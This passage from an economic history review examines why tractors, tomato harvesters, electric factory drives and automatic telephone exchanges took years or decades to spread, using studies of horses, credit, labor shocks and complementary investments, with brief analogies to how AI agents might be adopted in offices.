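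Gross then estimated what would have happened if tractors had spread as fast on corn land as on wheat land. In 1930 the share of Midwestern farms with a tractor would have been 6.6 percentage points higher, or 25.7 percent above the actual share. The labor saved would have equaled about a tenth of all hired farm labor in the region. By 1940 the difference would have almost vanished.

So the tractor's inability to weed corn caused a substantial delay, but it can't be the main reason most farms had no tractor in 1930. Even in Gross's scenario, about two thirds of Midwestern farms would have been without one. However, the estimate probably understates the effect of all residual tasks, because it uses wheat farms as the standard, and they also needed horses for some work. It also leaves out farms that grew mainly hay for livestock. In Michigan and Wisconsin, where such farms were common, tractor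 ownership caught up only in the 1940s.

Gross offers a reason the all-purpose tractor came late. A simple tractor could pull existing plows and grain harvesting equipment, so a company could sell it to wheat farmers at once. An all-purpose tractor cost more to develop and was most useful once other firms had designed implements for it. Those firms would earn part of the profit, so a tractor maker had less reason to invest in one than its value to farmers would justify.

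### What the frictionless model calls quality

Gross criticizes Manuelli and Seshadri for treating tractor quality as a single number. In their model, a tractor of twice the quality does twice as much work on every farm. Real improvements helped some farms more than others. A more powerful engine helped anyone who plowed, but high clearance was very useful to a corn grower in Iowa and almost useless to a wheat grower in Kansas.

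The model partly captures the Farmall's advantages. Corn growers were willing to pay extra for a tractor that could weed, and to the extent that this raised its price, it also raised the estimated quality of tractors. But the model spreads that gain over the whole country, so it can get the national number of tractors right without explaining why farmers in North Dakota bought them before farmers in Iowa.

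The limits that Gross measured may also have affected the model's estimate of how readily farmers replaced horses with tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that tractor work and horse work were very close substitutes. If horse work became 1 percent more expensive relative to tractor work, farmers would use about 5.5 percent more tractor work relative to horse work. But a corn grower in 1925 could not replace horses with a tractor for weeding, however cheap the tractor was. Since the estimate comes from decades in which tractors were taking over new tasks, some of the shift it attributes to prices may have happened because tractors could do more. If a farmer sold the last horses in 1938 because the new tractor could weed, the national figures would show a large shift to tractors after a small change in cost. The model's results depend heavily on this estimate. When Manuelli and Seshadri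 assumed that tractors and horses were much poorer substitutes, the model predicted far too few tractors.

Their main conclusion still holds for the corn grower of 1925, who was sensible to keep his horses. But he was sensible because no one had yet built a suitable tractor, and lower prices for existing tractors would have done little to change that. The two explanations also predict different patterns of adoption. If tractors improve gradually for all farms, more farms should switch each year. If farms need a full team of horses for a few tasks that tractors can't do, most farms of that type should wait until a machine can do those tasks and then switch within a few years, as corn counties did in the 1930s.

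### Cheap horses and the collapse of breeding

Many farms used both tractors and draft animals for a long time. The share of farms with both was 18.6 percent in 1940, 25 percent in 1945 and still 20.4 percent in 1954. From 1940 to 1954, the share with a tractor but no draft animals rose from 4.5 to 37.6 percent.

Before the war, farmers with tractors kept horses mainly because tractors couldn't do everything. Olmstead and Rhode judge that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s, so farmers who kept them after that must have had other reasons, including affection. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 percent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Many farmers let old horses live out their lives, which may be why the number of horses fell more slowly than Manuelli and Seshadri's model predicts.

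Horses had also become cheap, as one would expect once many farmers no longer needed them. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much as in 1915. Feed, the largest expense in keeping a horse, tended to get cheaper too, because tractors increased farm output, which lowered crop prices.

Horse prices fell even in places with hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of horses had halved since 1920. Tractors and cars had displaced horses on northern farms and in cities, and because horses were sold in a national market, prices fell in the South too. Caterpillar tractor dealers in California shipped horses they had taken in trade to southern buyers to reduce the local supply.

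If horses fell in price whenever tractors improved, the two would cost about the same for as long as farmers used both. That would help explain why studies of farm costs often found little difference between them. A small cost difference in 1925 is therefore poor evidence that the tractor had little advantage in the long run.

A better sign of what people expected is whether they thought it worth raising new horses. Olmstead and Rhode divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a colt to the age of three. They called this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which economists use to compare the market price of an asset with the cost of producing a new one. When the ratio is below one, buying a grown horse costs less than raising a colt.

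The ratio and the rate of breeding both fell sharply in the early 1920s. Over the whole period, a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the herd by about 7 to 9 percent. The number of licensed breeding males in six important states peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level a decade earlier. In 1931 the USDA warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the herd.

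The herd changed much more slowly. The number of horses and mules old enough to work didn't peak until 1923, and because so few young ones replaced them, their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. In 1930 they still supplied 60 percent of the horsepower in use. But by the mid-1920s they made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new horsepower that farmers added each year, except in 1932 and 1933, the worst years of the Depression. Most of the switch to tractors, measured by new investment, had therefore happened within about ten years of 1917, when Ford introduced the first mass-produced model.

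Farmers kept buying horses in the late 1920s, but most of these sales only moved existing horses from one farm to another. Tractors' share of new horsepower, however, overstates how many farmers had switched, because a single tractor added as much power as a large team of horses. In 1930 more than 86 percent of farms still had no tractor, and many of them could get by with aging horses or cheap ones from a neighbor.

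Olmstead and Rhode believe that cheap horses delayed the adoption of the tractor, especially in the South. Manuelli and Seshadri tested this by keeping horse prices at their 1910 level in their model, which hardly changed the number of tractors. They explain that the price of the animal is only a small part of the cost of horse work.

The disagreement is partly about which prices to count. Suppose a horse costs $150 and works for ten years, so interest and wear come to about $20 a year. Its feed costs $60 a year and the driver's time $120. If the price of the horse falls by half, the yearly cost drops from $200 to $190. If the price of feed also falls by half, the cost drops to $160. Manuelli and Seshadri say their test changed only the price of the animal. Olmstead and Rhode's argument also includes the price of feed, which could matter more.

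Neither study shows how long the delay was. Olmstead and Rhode have evidence that horses became cheaper, but no estimate of how many tractor sales this prevented, because they left horse and feed prices out of their comparison of states. Manuelli and Seshadri do estimate this, but only for the whole country, and a delay in the South could be hard to see in national figures. Cheap horses probably slowed the adoption of tractors somewhat where tractors had only a small advantage, but the fall in breeding meant the supply of cheap horses would run out.

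### Whether farmers lacked credit

Clarke's 1991 study is among those that found farmers too slow to buy tractors. As Gross summarizes it, Clarke calculated that in 1929 a tractor would pay on a Corn Belt farm of 100 acres or more. Only about half of the farms above that size had one, though the gap narrowed during the 1930s. Farms large enough for a tractor to pay were more likely to lack one where farmers had less cash and more mortgage debt. Clarke concluded that farmers had been short of money and credit, and that the New Deal, the federal government's response to the Depression, relieved this shortage with price supports and loans.

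If Clarke is right, thousands of farmers went for years without a machine that was cheaper than what they were using. Gross gives several reasons for doubt:

- About 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930, but only 25 percent had a tractor. White had earlier pointed out that farmers who supposedly could not get a loan for a tractor were buying cars for cash.
- Ford and International Harvester both lent money to customers who wanted a tractor.
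- Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the first to buy tractors in the 1920s, although wheat prices had collapsed and foreclosure rates there were close to 50 percent.

The cars are weaker evidence than they look, because a family that had spent its savings on a car might have had nothing left for a tractor, and might have valued the car more. The Dakotas are more convincing, since farmers there were in worse financial trouble than most and still bought tractors early. Gross's comparison of counties also gives a similar result after adjusting for mortgage debt, interest rates and New Deal spending. Credit therefore doesn't explain why corn counties lagged behind wheat counties, though a shortage of it could still have delayed purchases in both. Olmstead and Rhode think it likely that large farms could borrow on better terms than small ones and that a farmer's cash on hand affected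 when he bought a tractor.

The 100-acre threshold is a larger problem for Clarke's argument. Olmstead and Rhode warn that thresholds for tractors are very sensitive to small errors, because horses and tractors cost nearly the same. Researchers disagree about which had the higher fixed costs, since horses must be fed even when they aren't working. A single threshold is also hard to define for a farm that would use a tractor for some tasks and horses for others. A corn grower with 100 acres who could sell only one or two horses after buying an ordinary tractor might well have lost money on the purchase.

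By 1929 a corn grower could avoid this problem by buying a Farmall. Clarke's explanation may well be right for farmers who wanted one but couldn't pay for it. But all-purpose tractors like the Farmall were still new and fairly scarce. The four most important makers built about 146,000 of them between 1925 and 1930, compared with 759,000 of the older type. Many farmers may not have seen one at work before the Depression began.

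The Depression then gave farmers other reasons to wait. Farm wages halved, so replacing labor saved less money. By 1929 International Harvester and Deere together had 81 percent of the market for wheeled tractors, and makers hardly lowered their prices between 1929 and 1933. Other prices fell, so tractors became more expensive in real terms. Even a farmer with plenty of credit could reasonably have put off buying one in those years.

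To find out how many of Clarke's farmers would really have saved money, researchers would need to know what each farm grew, how many horses it could have sold and what it could borrow. Olmstead and Rhode know of no data set that follows individual farms in such detail, so they and Gross had to use state and county averages.

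## Natural experiments with the supply of farm labor

Farm wages, tractor prices and tractor designs all changed in the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of the switch to machines was due to scarcer labor. Economists have looked for events that took workers away suddenly, for reasons unrelated to machinery. Two of the best studied are the end of a guest-worker program in 1964 and a flood in 1927.

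### The end of the bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican workers, called *braceros*, for a season at a time. At its height, the program supplied almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy's administration believed that braceros held down the wages of American farm workers, and in March 1962 it sharply raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros. President Johnson's administration ended the program on the last day of 1964.

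*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) tested whether American workers gained from losing the braceros. The researchers used government archives to work out what share of each state's hired seasonal farm workers were Mexican in 1955. The share was above 20 percent in six states, including California and Texas, and lower in 17 others, while 23 states had no braceros. If losing the braceros raised wages, wages should have grown faster after 1964 in the states that had relied on them most. Comparing growth rather than levels removes lasting differences between states, such as the quality of their land, and subtracting the growth in other states removes national trends.

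Clemens and colleagues also calculated how much the loss of braceros should have raised wages. In a state where braceros had been 30 percent of the workers, wages would have risen by about 12 percent if farmers had changed nothing else, and by about 3 percent if they had only bought more of the equipment they already used. Instead, wages in such a state fell by an estimated 2.5 percent relative to states without braceros, with a margin of error from a 6 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. The number of Americans in seasonal farm work didn't rise either.

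Their explanation is that farmers switched to methods that needed fewer people. Suppose picking an acre of tomatoes takes 100 hours by hand, or 50 hours plus $75 to use a machine. At $1.50 an hour, both methods cost $150, so growers have no reason to prefer one. A district that picks 1,000 acres by hand uses 100,000 hours of labor. If it loses 30 percent of its workers, growers can still bring in the whole crop by picking 600 acres with machines and 400 by hand. That takes the 70,000 hours of labor they have left, so no one has to pay more than $1.50 an hour.

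In *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, Kaestner (2020) argued that problems with the data made the wage comparison unreliable and its conclusion "tentative at best". Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020) replied in *Comment on Kaestner* that he had ignored their checks and had not reanalyzed their data. They also rejected his suggestion that a wave of illegal migrants had replaced the braceros. In their original study, they had found that over 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 were registered as having gone home, and that border arrests did not rise much in the next few years.

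Some of the gaps in the data are real. For instance, the daily wage series omits California in most years, though the hourly series includes it and gives a similar result. The dispute matters less for the speed of mechanization, because that evidence comes from counts of machines and harvests.

### The tomato harvester

California's growers of canning tomatoes had used more braceros than growers of any other crop. According to UC Davis' *tomato harvester*, a history from the university where the machine originated, they feared in 1963 that they would lose 80 percent of their pickers. They could already buy a mechanical harvester, but few had done so. The figures below combine The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*, a museum history, with counts from de la Peña (2013), Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry* and Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization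 of agriculture* (2016):

| Year | Harvesters in California | Share of canning tomatoes picked by machine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 1963 | about 60 | 1 |
| 1965 | about 250 | 20–25 |
| 1966 | 512 or more | 70 |
| 1967 | about 1,000 | 80 |
| 1968 | over 1,450 | 90–95 |
| 1970 | – | 95 or more |

(The museum gives 512 as the total for 1966, but Soundings gives it as that year's sales, which fits the later totals better.) The harvester's 10-90 lag was therefore three or four years, compared with about 34 years for the tractor.

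Much of the slow work was already done by then. Pickers went through a field several times and took only the ripe fruit, but the harvester cut the vines and took everything in one pass, so it needed tomatoes that ripened together, came off the vine easily and survived rough handling. Miyao and Hartsough (2010) recount that Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at Davis, began selecting for these traits decades before the program ended. By 1949 he was working with Coby Lorenzen, an agricultural engineer who was designing the machine. The harvester and a suitable tomato, the VF145, were on sale by 1961 or 1962. This complementary investment took at least twelve years, and growers paid for only part of it because both men worked at a public university.

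The growers still had to make changes of their own. Tomato growing moved from the small fields around Sacramento to the flat, reliably irrigated country around Fresno, according to de la Peña. USDA's *California Processing Tomatoes, 1920-2006* (2007) records that in 1965, the first season without braceros, output fell by 18 percent and the price growers received rose by 40 percent. In 1966 output was above its 1964 level.

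The loss of labor seems to have come from outside the industry, not from growers letting the program end because they had the harvester and no longer needed the workers. Clemens and colleagues cite research showing that support in Congress collapsed in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros. The episode shows that once pickers are scarce, a machine that already works can take over nearly a whole crop within a few years. But the harvester did not replace all the pickers, because it only about doubled each worker's output.

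California's experience is much weaker evidence of how fast growers would have bought harvesters if the braceros had stayed. By the end of 1964 the machine had been on sale for only three or four seasons. Its small share of the crop may mean that growers saw no reason to change while labor was cheap, or that new machines usually start slowly. The best available comparison is Ohio, where growers had no braceros to lose and machine picking did not jump after 1964. This is some evidence that scarcity, rather than a better harvester, determined the timing in California. But Ohio is only one state, with a different climate, so it is a poor guide to what California would have done. The missing case, in which the braceros stayed, is the closest to an office considering an AI agent, since the office usually still has its staff.

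### Crops without a machine, and new patents

Growers of most other bracero crops could not buy a machine to replace their pickers. Clemens and colleagues compared the output of nine crops in exposed and unexposed states, setting each state's 1964 output at 100. In the exposed states, output of tomatoes and cotton, which both had harvesting machines, fell only modestly and soon recovered. Output of sugar beets, for which machines could do part of the work, fell further and for longer. Output of five of the other six crops (asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers and citrus) fell sharply and stayed low.

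Farmers who could not replace their workers grew less. This limited how far wages could rise, because at some point a lettuce grower could earn more by planting something else than by offering higher wages to attract more workers.

Scarce labor also gave inventors a reason to develop machines that farms still lacked. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San 2021) counts American patents for harvesting and mowing equipment that mention any of 16 crops. The share of seasonal work done by foreign workers had ranged from 2 percent for tobacco to 55 percent for lettuce. After 1964, patents for the eight crops that had depended most on foreign workers rose to about two and a half times the number implied by the trend in the other eight.

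The increase in patents began almost at once, peaked after three or four years and lasted at least 15. San infers from the quick start that some inventions were nearly finished when the program ended, and from the long duration that most were new. The effect was strongest for harvesting, which took about half of all the labor on these crops. The number of patents for working the soil, which took far less labor, did not clearly change.

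Sixteen crops is a small sample, and growers had not chosen at random which crops to pick with braceros. To address the non-random choice, San also predicted each crop's use of foreign labor from how far from Mexico it was grown and how many people of Mexican origin had lived nearby in 1940. Neither should affect the trend in patents except through the supply of workers, and the estimated effect was somewhat larger with this method. But a patent does not put a machine in use, and output of the crops without machines was still down in 1970, five years after patents began to rise.

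San's data on land prices are more direct evidence on whether growers had been wrong to keep their braceros. Farm values fell in the counties most exposed to the end of the program, relative to less exposed ones, and had not recovered by 1982. If machines had already been much cheaper than braceros, losing the braceros should have cost landowners little. The county figures combine crops that had a machine with crops that did not, so they don't isolate the effect for tomatoes. On the whole, though, farmers seem to have bought machines because they could no longer hire braceros, who had been their best option.

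San suggests that the same feedback could slow AI. If AI systems leave more people looking for work and so hold down wages, there is less to gain from inventing the next labor-saving system. It is hard to say how strong this effect would be. Because the same AI model can serve many occupations, while a tomato harvester serves one crop, low wages in one occupation would matter less to the model's developer.

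### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles, much of it cotton land. White planters there depended on Black tenants and laborers and tried hard to keep them. They controlled many of the refugee camps, where guards forced Black families to work and beat people who tried to leave. Many displaced families still moved to Chicago and other northern cities.

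In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) compared flooded and dry counties among 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by about 14 percent in a fully flooded county relative to a dry one in the same state. The total population hardly changed, because white families moved in. Planters had lost especially cheap labor, more than labor in general.

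Planters in the flooded counties mechanized slowly. In 1930 their farm machinery was worth no more than the comparison with dry counties would predict. By 1940 it was worth 46 to 81 percent more, depending on which differences between counties the estimate adjusts for. The flooded counties had about 4 extra tractors per 100 farms in 1940 and 17 in 1954, a difference that was large in percentage terms but small in numbers. Planters there also added mules and horses until 1940, and gave them up faster than their neighbors only in the 1950s.

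The gap in machinery between flooded and dry counties kept growing, which suggests that planters were not simply replacing tools destroyed by the flood with newer ones. Replacement would have raised investment right after the flood, and the dry counties would have caught up as their own tools wore out. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at counties near other large southern rivers, which had not flooded, and found no similar loss of Black population or growth in machinery. The estimates for the 1950s and 1960s are less secure, since many other things had changed in the South by then.

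Land values did not rise after the flood, so buyers of farmland apparently did not think that mechanizing had made the plantations more profitable. Land values in the bracero counties suggest the same about farms there. But the plantations mechanized much more slowly than California's tomato fields, partly because the Depression made labor cheap again within a few years. The larger reason is that planters in 1927 had no practical machine for picking cotton, although they could buy tractors.

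### Cotton tenants and the cotton picker

Cotton plantations needed the most workers in the fall, to pick the crop. To secure them, planters signed up tenant families for the whole year and paid them with housing, a share of the crop, and advances of food or money. The economic historian Warren Whatley, whose work Hornbeck and Naidu draw on, argued that these yearly contracts made tractors less profitable. A tractor reduced the labor of planting and cultivating cotton by about 30 percent, but a planter who needed the same families for the harvest could not let any of them go in the spring.

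Suppose a plantation needs 40 people in spring and 60 at picking time, and a tractor reduces the spring number to 28. A planter who hires by the day saves the wages of 12 people all spring, but one with 60 tenants on yearly contracts saves almost nothing on labor, because the tenants receive the same share of the crop whether or not they plow. Planters kept tenants for picking just as corn farmers kept horses for weeding, but contracts also kept the tenants on the farm.

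If Whatley is right, how workers were employed mattered as well as how much they cost. The crop alone can't explain the South's delay, because California's cotton growers mechanized earlier. Whatley also argued that New Deal farm programs pushed many tenants off plantations in the 1930s, and that the larger supply of people available to pick for day wages encouraged planters to buy tractors. The flood could have had a similar effect where it broke up the old arrangements, and a 1939 survey of the Mississippi Delta found many planters turning to wage labor and large machinery together.

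Farms still needed tenants until a machine could pick the cotton too, which happened on a large scale only after World War II. Peterson and Kislev found that higher nonfarm wages did more than the machine to end hand picking. This fits the evidence from the flood and the bracero program that farms can lose workers first and adopt machines afterward. But it is weaker evidence because no outside event had suddenly removed the pickers, and it doesn't show that higher wages would have ended hand picking without the machine. The asparagus and strawberry growers of 1965 had also lost their workers, but they had no machine to buy, so most could only produce less.

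## Histories of electric factories and automatic telephone exchanges

Cotton planters had to wait for someone to build a mechanical picker, but factory owners and telephone companies were slow to adopt machines that already existed. Factory owners had a reliable electric motor from 1885, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery. The automatic telephone switch was invented in 1889, but the country's largest telephone company did not replace its last local operators until 1978. Much of the benefit of both machines depended on other changes their owners had to make first.

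### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine usually drove all the machines in a steam-powered factory. The engine turned "line shafts", metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and keeping them moving took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole building.

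The first electric motors only replaced the steam engine. In the 1890s a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put two motors in its basement and ran them on cheap power from a dam upriver. One motor drove 1,200 looms and the other 500, through the same kind of shafts and belts as before, and the mill's way of working did not change.

Some manufacturers soon went further and divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. They could then stop one department while another kept working, and typically cut their coal use by 20 to 25 percent. They could also put departments in separate wings, which belts from a central engine could hardly have reached.

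In the last step, called unit drive, factories put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. This required five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's hardest work. But factories could now arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. With no belts overhead, cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the plant, and lamps and skylights could light the floor properly. Machines no longer had to be close to an engine, and roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, so a new factory could be a light, single-story building. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the space it already had.

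Cheaper power was only a small part of the gain from electrification. Fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of the cost of a factory's output, so even a 25 percent saving reduced total costs by less than 1 percent. But in 1901 an engineering professor reported that factories often got 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. For example, a factory that spends $100,000 a year apart from materials, including $3,000 on coal, would save at most $750 by using motors to turn its old shafts. A new layout that raised output by 20 percent would give it $20,000 worth of extra work, but it would first have to pay for the motors and rearrange the building.

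### Why the gains came in the 1920s

Paul David, the economist who had explained the reaper by farm size, made electrification a standard case of delayed gains in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. (A dynamo is an electric generator, and David hoped its history would help economists understand computers.) As History News Network retells the argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient. Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came:

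| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery (%) | Output per hour of work (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25 | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53 | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78 | 220 | 107 |

The share of electric motors grew about as fast in the 1910s as in the 1920s, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and then by 72 percent in the next ten years. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the jump to a new kind of factory built around electric power. The timing fits Devine's conclusion that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after World War I. No one counted how many factories used each system, though, so Devine inferred the timing from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machines.

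Devine also explains why manufacturers took so long. Few were willing to write off engines and shafts that still worked, as Salter's rule predicts, so the plants designed around unit drive were mainly new ones. Toolmakers were also slow to change. In 1901 they still built most machine tools to run from a belt, and a 1928 textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

Electricity from utilities became cheap and widely available only late in the period. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, so a firm that wanted motors often had to own a power plant too. Utilities then lowered the cost of power by building large steam turbines and transmitting electricity over longer distances. By 1919, 57 percent of motor capacity ran on purchased electricity, and many small manufacturers could get electric power for the first time.

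Engineers and managers also had to learn how to use the motors well. Engineers debated group and unit drive at technical meetings from 1895 to 1904, and one at General Electric still recommended group drive for many purposes in 1926. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because motors alone did not make a factory more productive. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that workers had more freedom in the new factories, so owners had to change how they recruited, trained and paid them. It also notes that new limits on immigration raised wages, which would have made saving labor more worthwhile, as higher wages did on farms.

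Researchers disagree about how much of the 1920s surge was due to electricity. David and others estimate that it accounted for between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025). The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), points out that productivity grew in many sectors at once and gives more credit to America's tolerance of "creative destruction", in which new firms and methods drive out old ones. But electricity could also be expected to produce broad growth, since almost every industry used it. Stronger evidence against David's view comes from *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, in which Ristuccia and Solomou studied electricity use in American, British, French, German and Japanese manufacturing and found no general productivity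 bonus.

### Testing the explanation on industries and factories

David's account implies that even manufacturers who could get cheap electricity needed many years to reorganize. Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, tested whether electrification instead took decades because some uses were technically harder than others. For urban transit, printing and papermaking, Goldfarb identified when engineers had found a workable way to use electric motors, then compared how fast firms adopted them before and after that date. Firms generally switched quickly once a solution existed, much as corn farmers bought tractors soon after the Farmall appeared, which supports the technical explanation. However, if a researcher dates a workable solution partly by when firms began to buy it, adoption will look quick in every industry.

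Early electricity was much cheaper near a hydroelectric plant, which should have helped industries that used a lot of power, such as steel, more than industries that used little. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares how far heavy users pulled ahead of light users in counties within 70 kilometers of a plant and in counties farther away. The difference was visible by 1900, and by 1920 being near a plant had raised output per worker in a typical heavy user by about 10 percent relative to a typical light user. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the heavy users near plants had also invested in more equipment and changed their mix of workers.

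When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long lag. They conclude that electricity brought gains quickly where it was cheap, but that gains took longer to appear nationally because most early users had little to gain. Their figures are county totals, so some of the quick gains may have come from new factories designed for electricity rather than from old ones that reorganized.

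Damron used state reports to follow 714 individual cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of mills that used electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10 percent relative to mills that did not. Extra machines and power explain little of this gain, and the mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron therefore attributes most of the gain to better layouts.

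Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced hardly more. This supports the idea that a factory gains little from adding motors to its old equipment, although the fully electric mills may have been better run or newer.

The mills that waited to electrify had understandable reasons. Water-powered mills, which were cheap to run, switched later than steam-powered ones. After 1915 nearly all new mills used electricity from the start. Only 19 of the 136 that opened after 1919 did not; three of those had taken over an old factory, and five were in towns with no other electric mill. But Damron doesn't know what it would have cost each mill to convert, and so can't tell whether the late ones were losing money by waiting.

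Reorganizing a factory was clearly worthwhile, and these studies suggest that it did not have to take decades. Where power was cheap and owners were building new plants, the gains came within about ten years. So expensive power and old but working plants probably held back more factories than slow learning did.

### Replacing telephone operators

Electricity changed how factory work was organized more than it replaced the workers. Damron found no clear drop in employment at mills that electrified. Automatic telephone exchanges, by contrast, did the operators' main job, which was to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T ran most of the American telephone network through regional companies, and by the 1920s more than half its employees were operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers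 and census records to study how AT&T replaced them.

Some small telephone companies bought automatic switches in the 1890s, but AT&T tested them in the early 1900s and found no real savings and no better service. The machines took another decade to become as fast and accurate as operators, so for most of the first thirty years AT&T had no better machine to adopt. In 1917 it began to recommend automatic switching for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. Customers of an AT&T company first dialed their own calls in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, closed in 1978.

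Switching was hard to automate because so much else depended on the operator. She helped callers who didn't know the number, timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill. Without her, AT&T needed new ways to handle billing, information and emergencies. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges or put up new buildings, hire people to maintain the equipment, and ask regulators to approve new rates. Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented it.

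Telephone numbers were also a problem, because a caller in a large city gave the operator the name of an exchange and a four-digit number, but a dial had only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits, so callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how links between tasks can make a cheaper machine a bad purchase. In the model, a company saves money on each task it automates, and also when connected tasks use the same method. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that switching and billing a call together cost 100 cents, minus 10 cents for each task that is automated and minus 15 cents if both tasks use the same method. The call then costs 85 cents if people do both tasks, 90 cents if only switching is automated, and 65 cents if both are. Automating switching alone raises the cost of a call, even though the switch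 is cheaper than an operator. The company saves money only if it automates both tasks, and it has to pay for two new systems first.

### Why large exchanges came first

By the 1920s AT&T knew how to make these changes, but it took another fifty years to complete them. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the size of the exchanges. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. *Q* subscribers can form *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 subscribers have about half a million possible connections and 45,000 have more than a billion. In a large city, a call might pass through two or three operators, who had to know more exchanges and reach more positions on the switchboard.

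If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, an exchange ten times as large saves about a hundred times as much by automating. As with the reaper, adoption is worthwhile only above a certain size, but here the benefit rises much faster with size. Among the 50 largest cities in the study, 98 percent had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. These differences partly reflect how cities were counted, since a city with many exchanges needed to convert only one to be included. More than 40 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, so the early equipment offered little benefit to a large part of the network.

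Companies also automated for reasons other than size. Some of the first buyers of automatic switches were small rural companies that found it difficult to keep an operator on duty all night.

AT&T's managers also worried about running out of operators. One predicted in 1930 that the company would soon need most of the young women it was willing to hire. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert to automatic exchanges any earlier. The tomato harvester, by contrast, spread when growers lost their pickers. Operators were scarce mainly because AT&T needed so many, especially in large cities.

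### How typical the slow cases are

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have given it less reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators let it raise rates to pay for new equipment, and that other countries were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991. But state monopolies ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison doesn't show how fast competing companies would have automated.

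Company records and engineers' debates show what people tried and what went wrong, so they are good evidence of how a delay came about. They are poor evidence of how common such delays are, because historians return to the dynamo and the telephone exchange for the very reason that they took so long, and there is much less to write about a machine that fits easily into existing work. The collections of 10-90 lags described earlier, most of them between 15 and 30 years, are a better guide to what is usual, although they also omit machines that were never widely adopted.

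Feigenbaum and Gross mention several innovations that needed few other changes. Antibiotics spread quickly without much change in how doctors worked, and washing machines took over a chore that few other tasks depended on. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that the number of connections between a task and the work around it helps predict how hard the task will be to automate. By that standard, a company could let an AI agent sort receipts without changing much else. An agent that approves payments would be harder to introduce, because the company would also have to change its budgets, audits and dealings with suppliers.

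### What happened to the operators

The switch to dial service took decades across the country, but it was sudden for the operators in each town. Most towns had a single exchange, which switched on one day, often after AT&T had hired temporary operators for the last few months. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by a third to a half. Those who stayed handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and were older on average than the operators employed before the switch. Telephone companies also hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, but far fewer than the operators they no longer needed.

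In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that converted to automatic exchanges at different times between 1920 and 1940, and used linked census records to follow individual operators. Ten years after their city converted, women who had been operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working.

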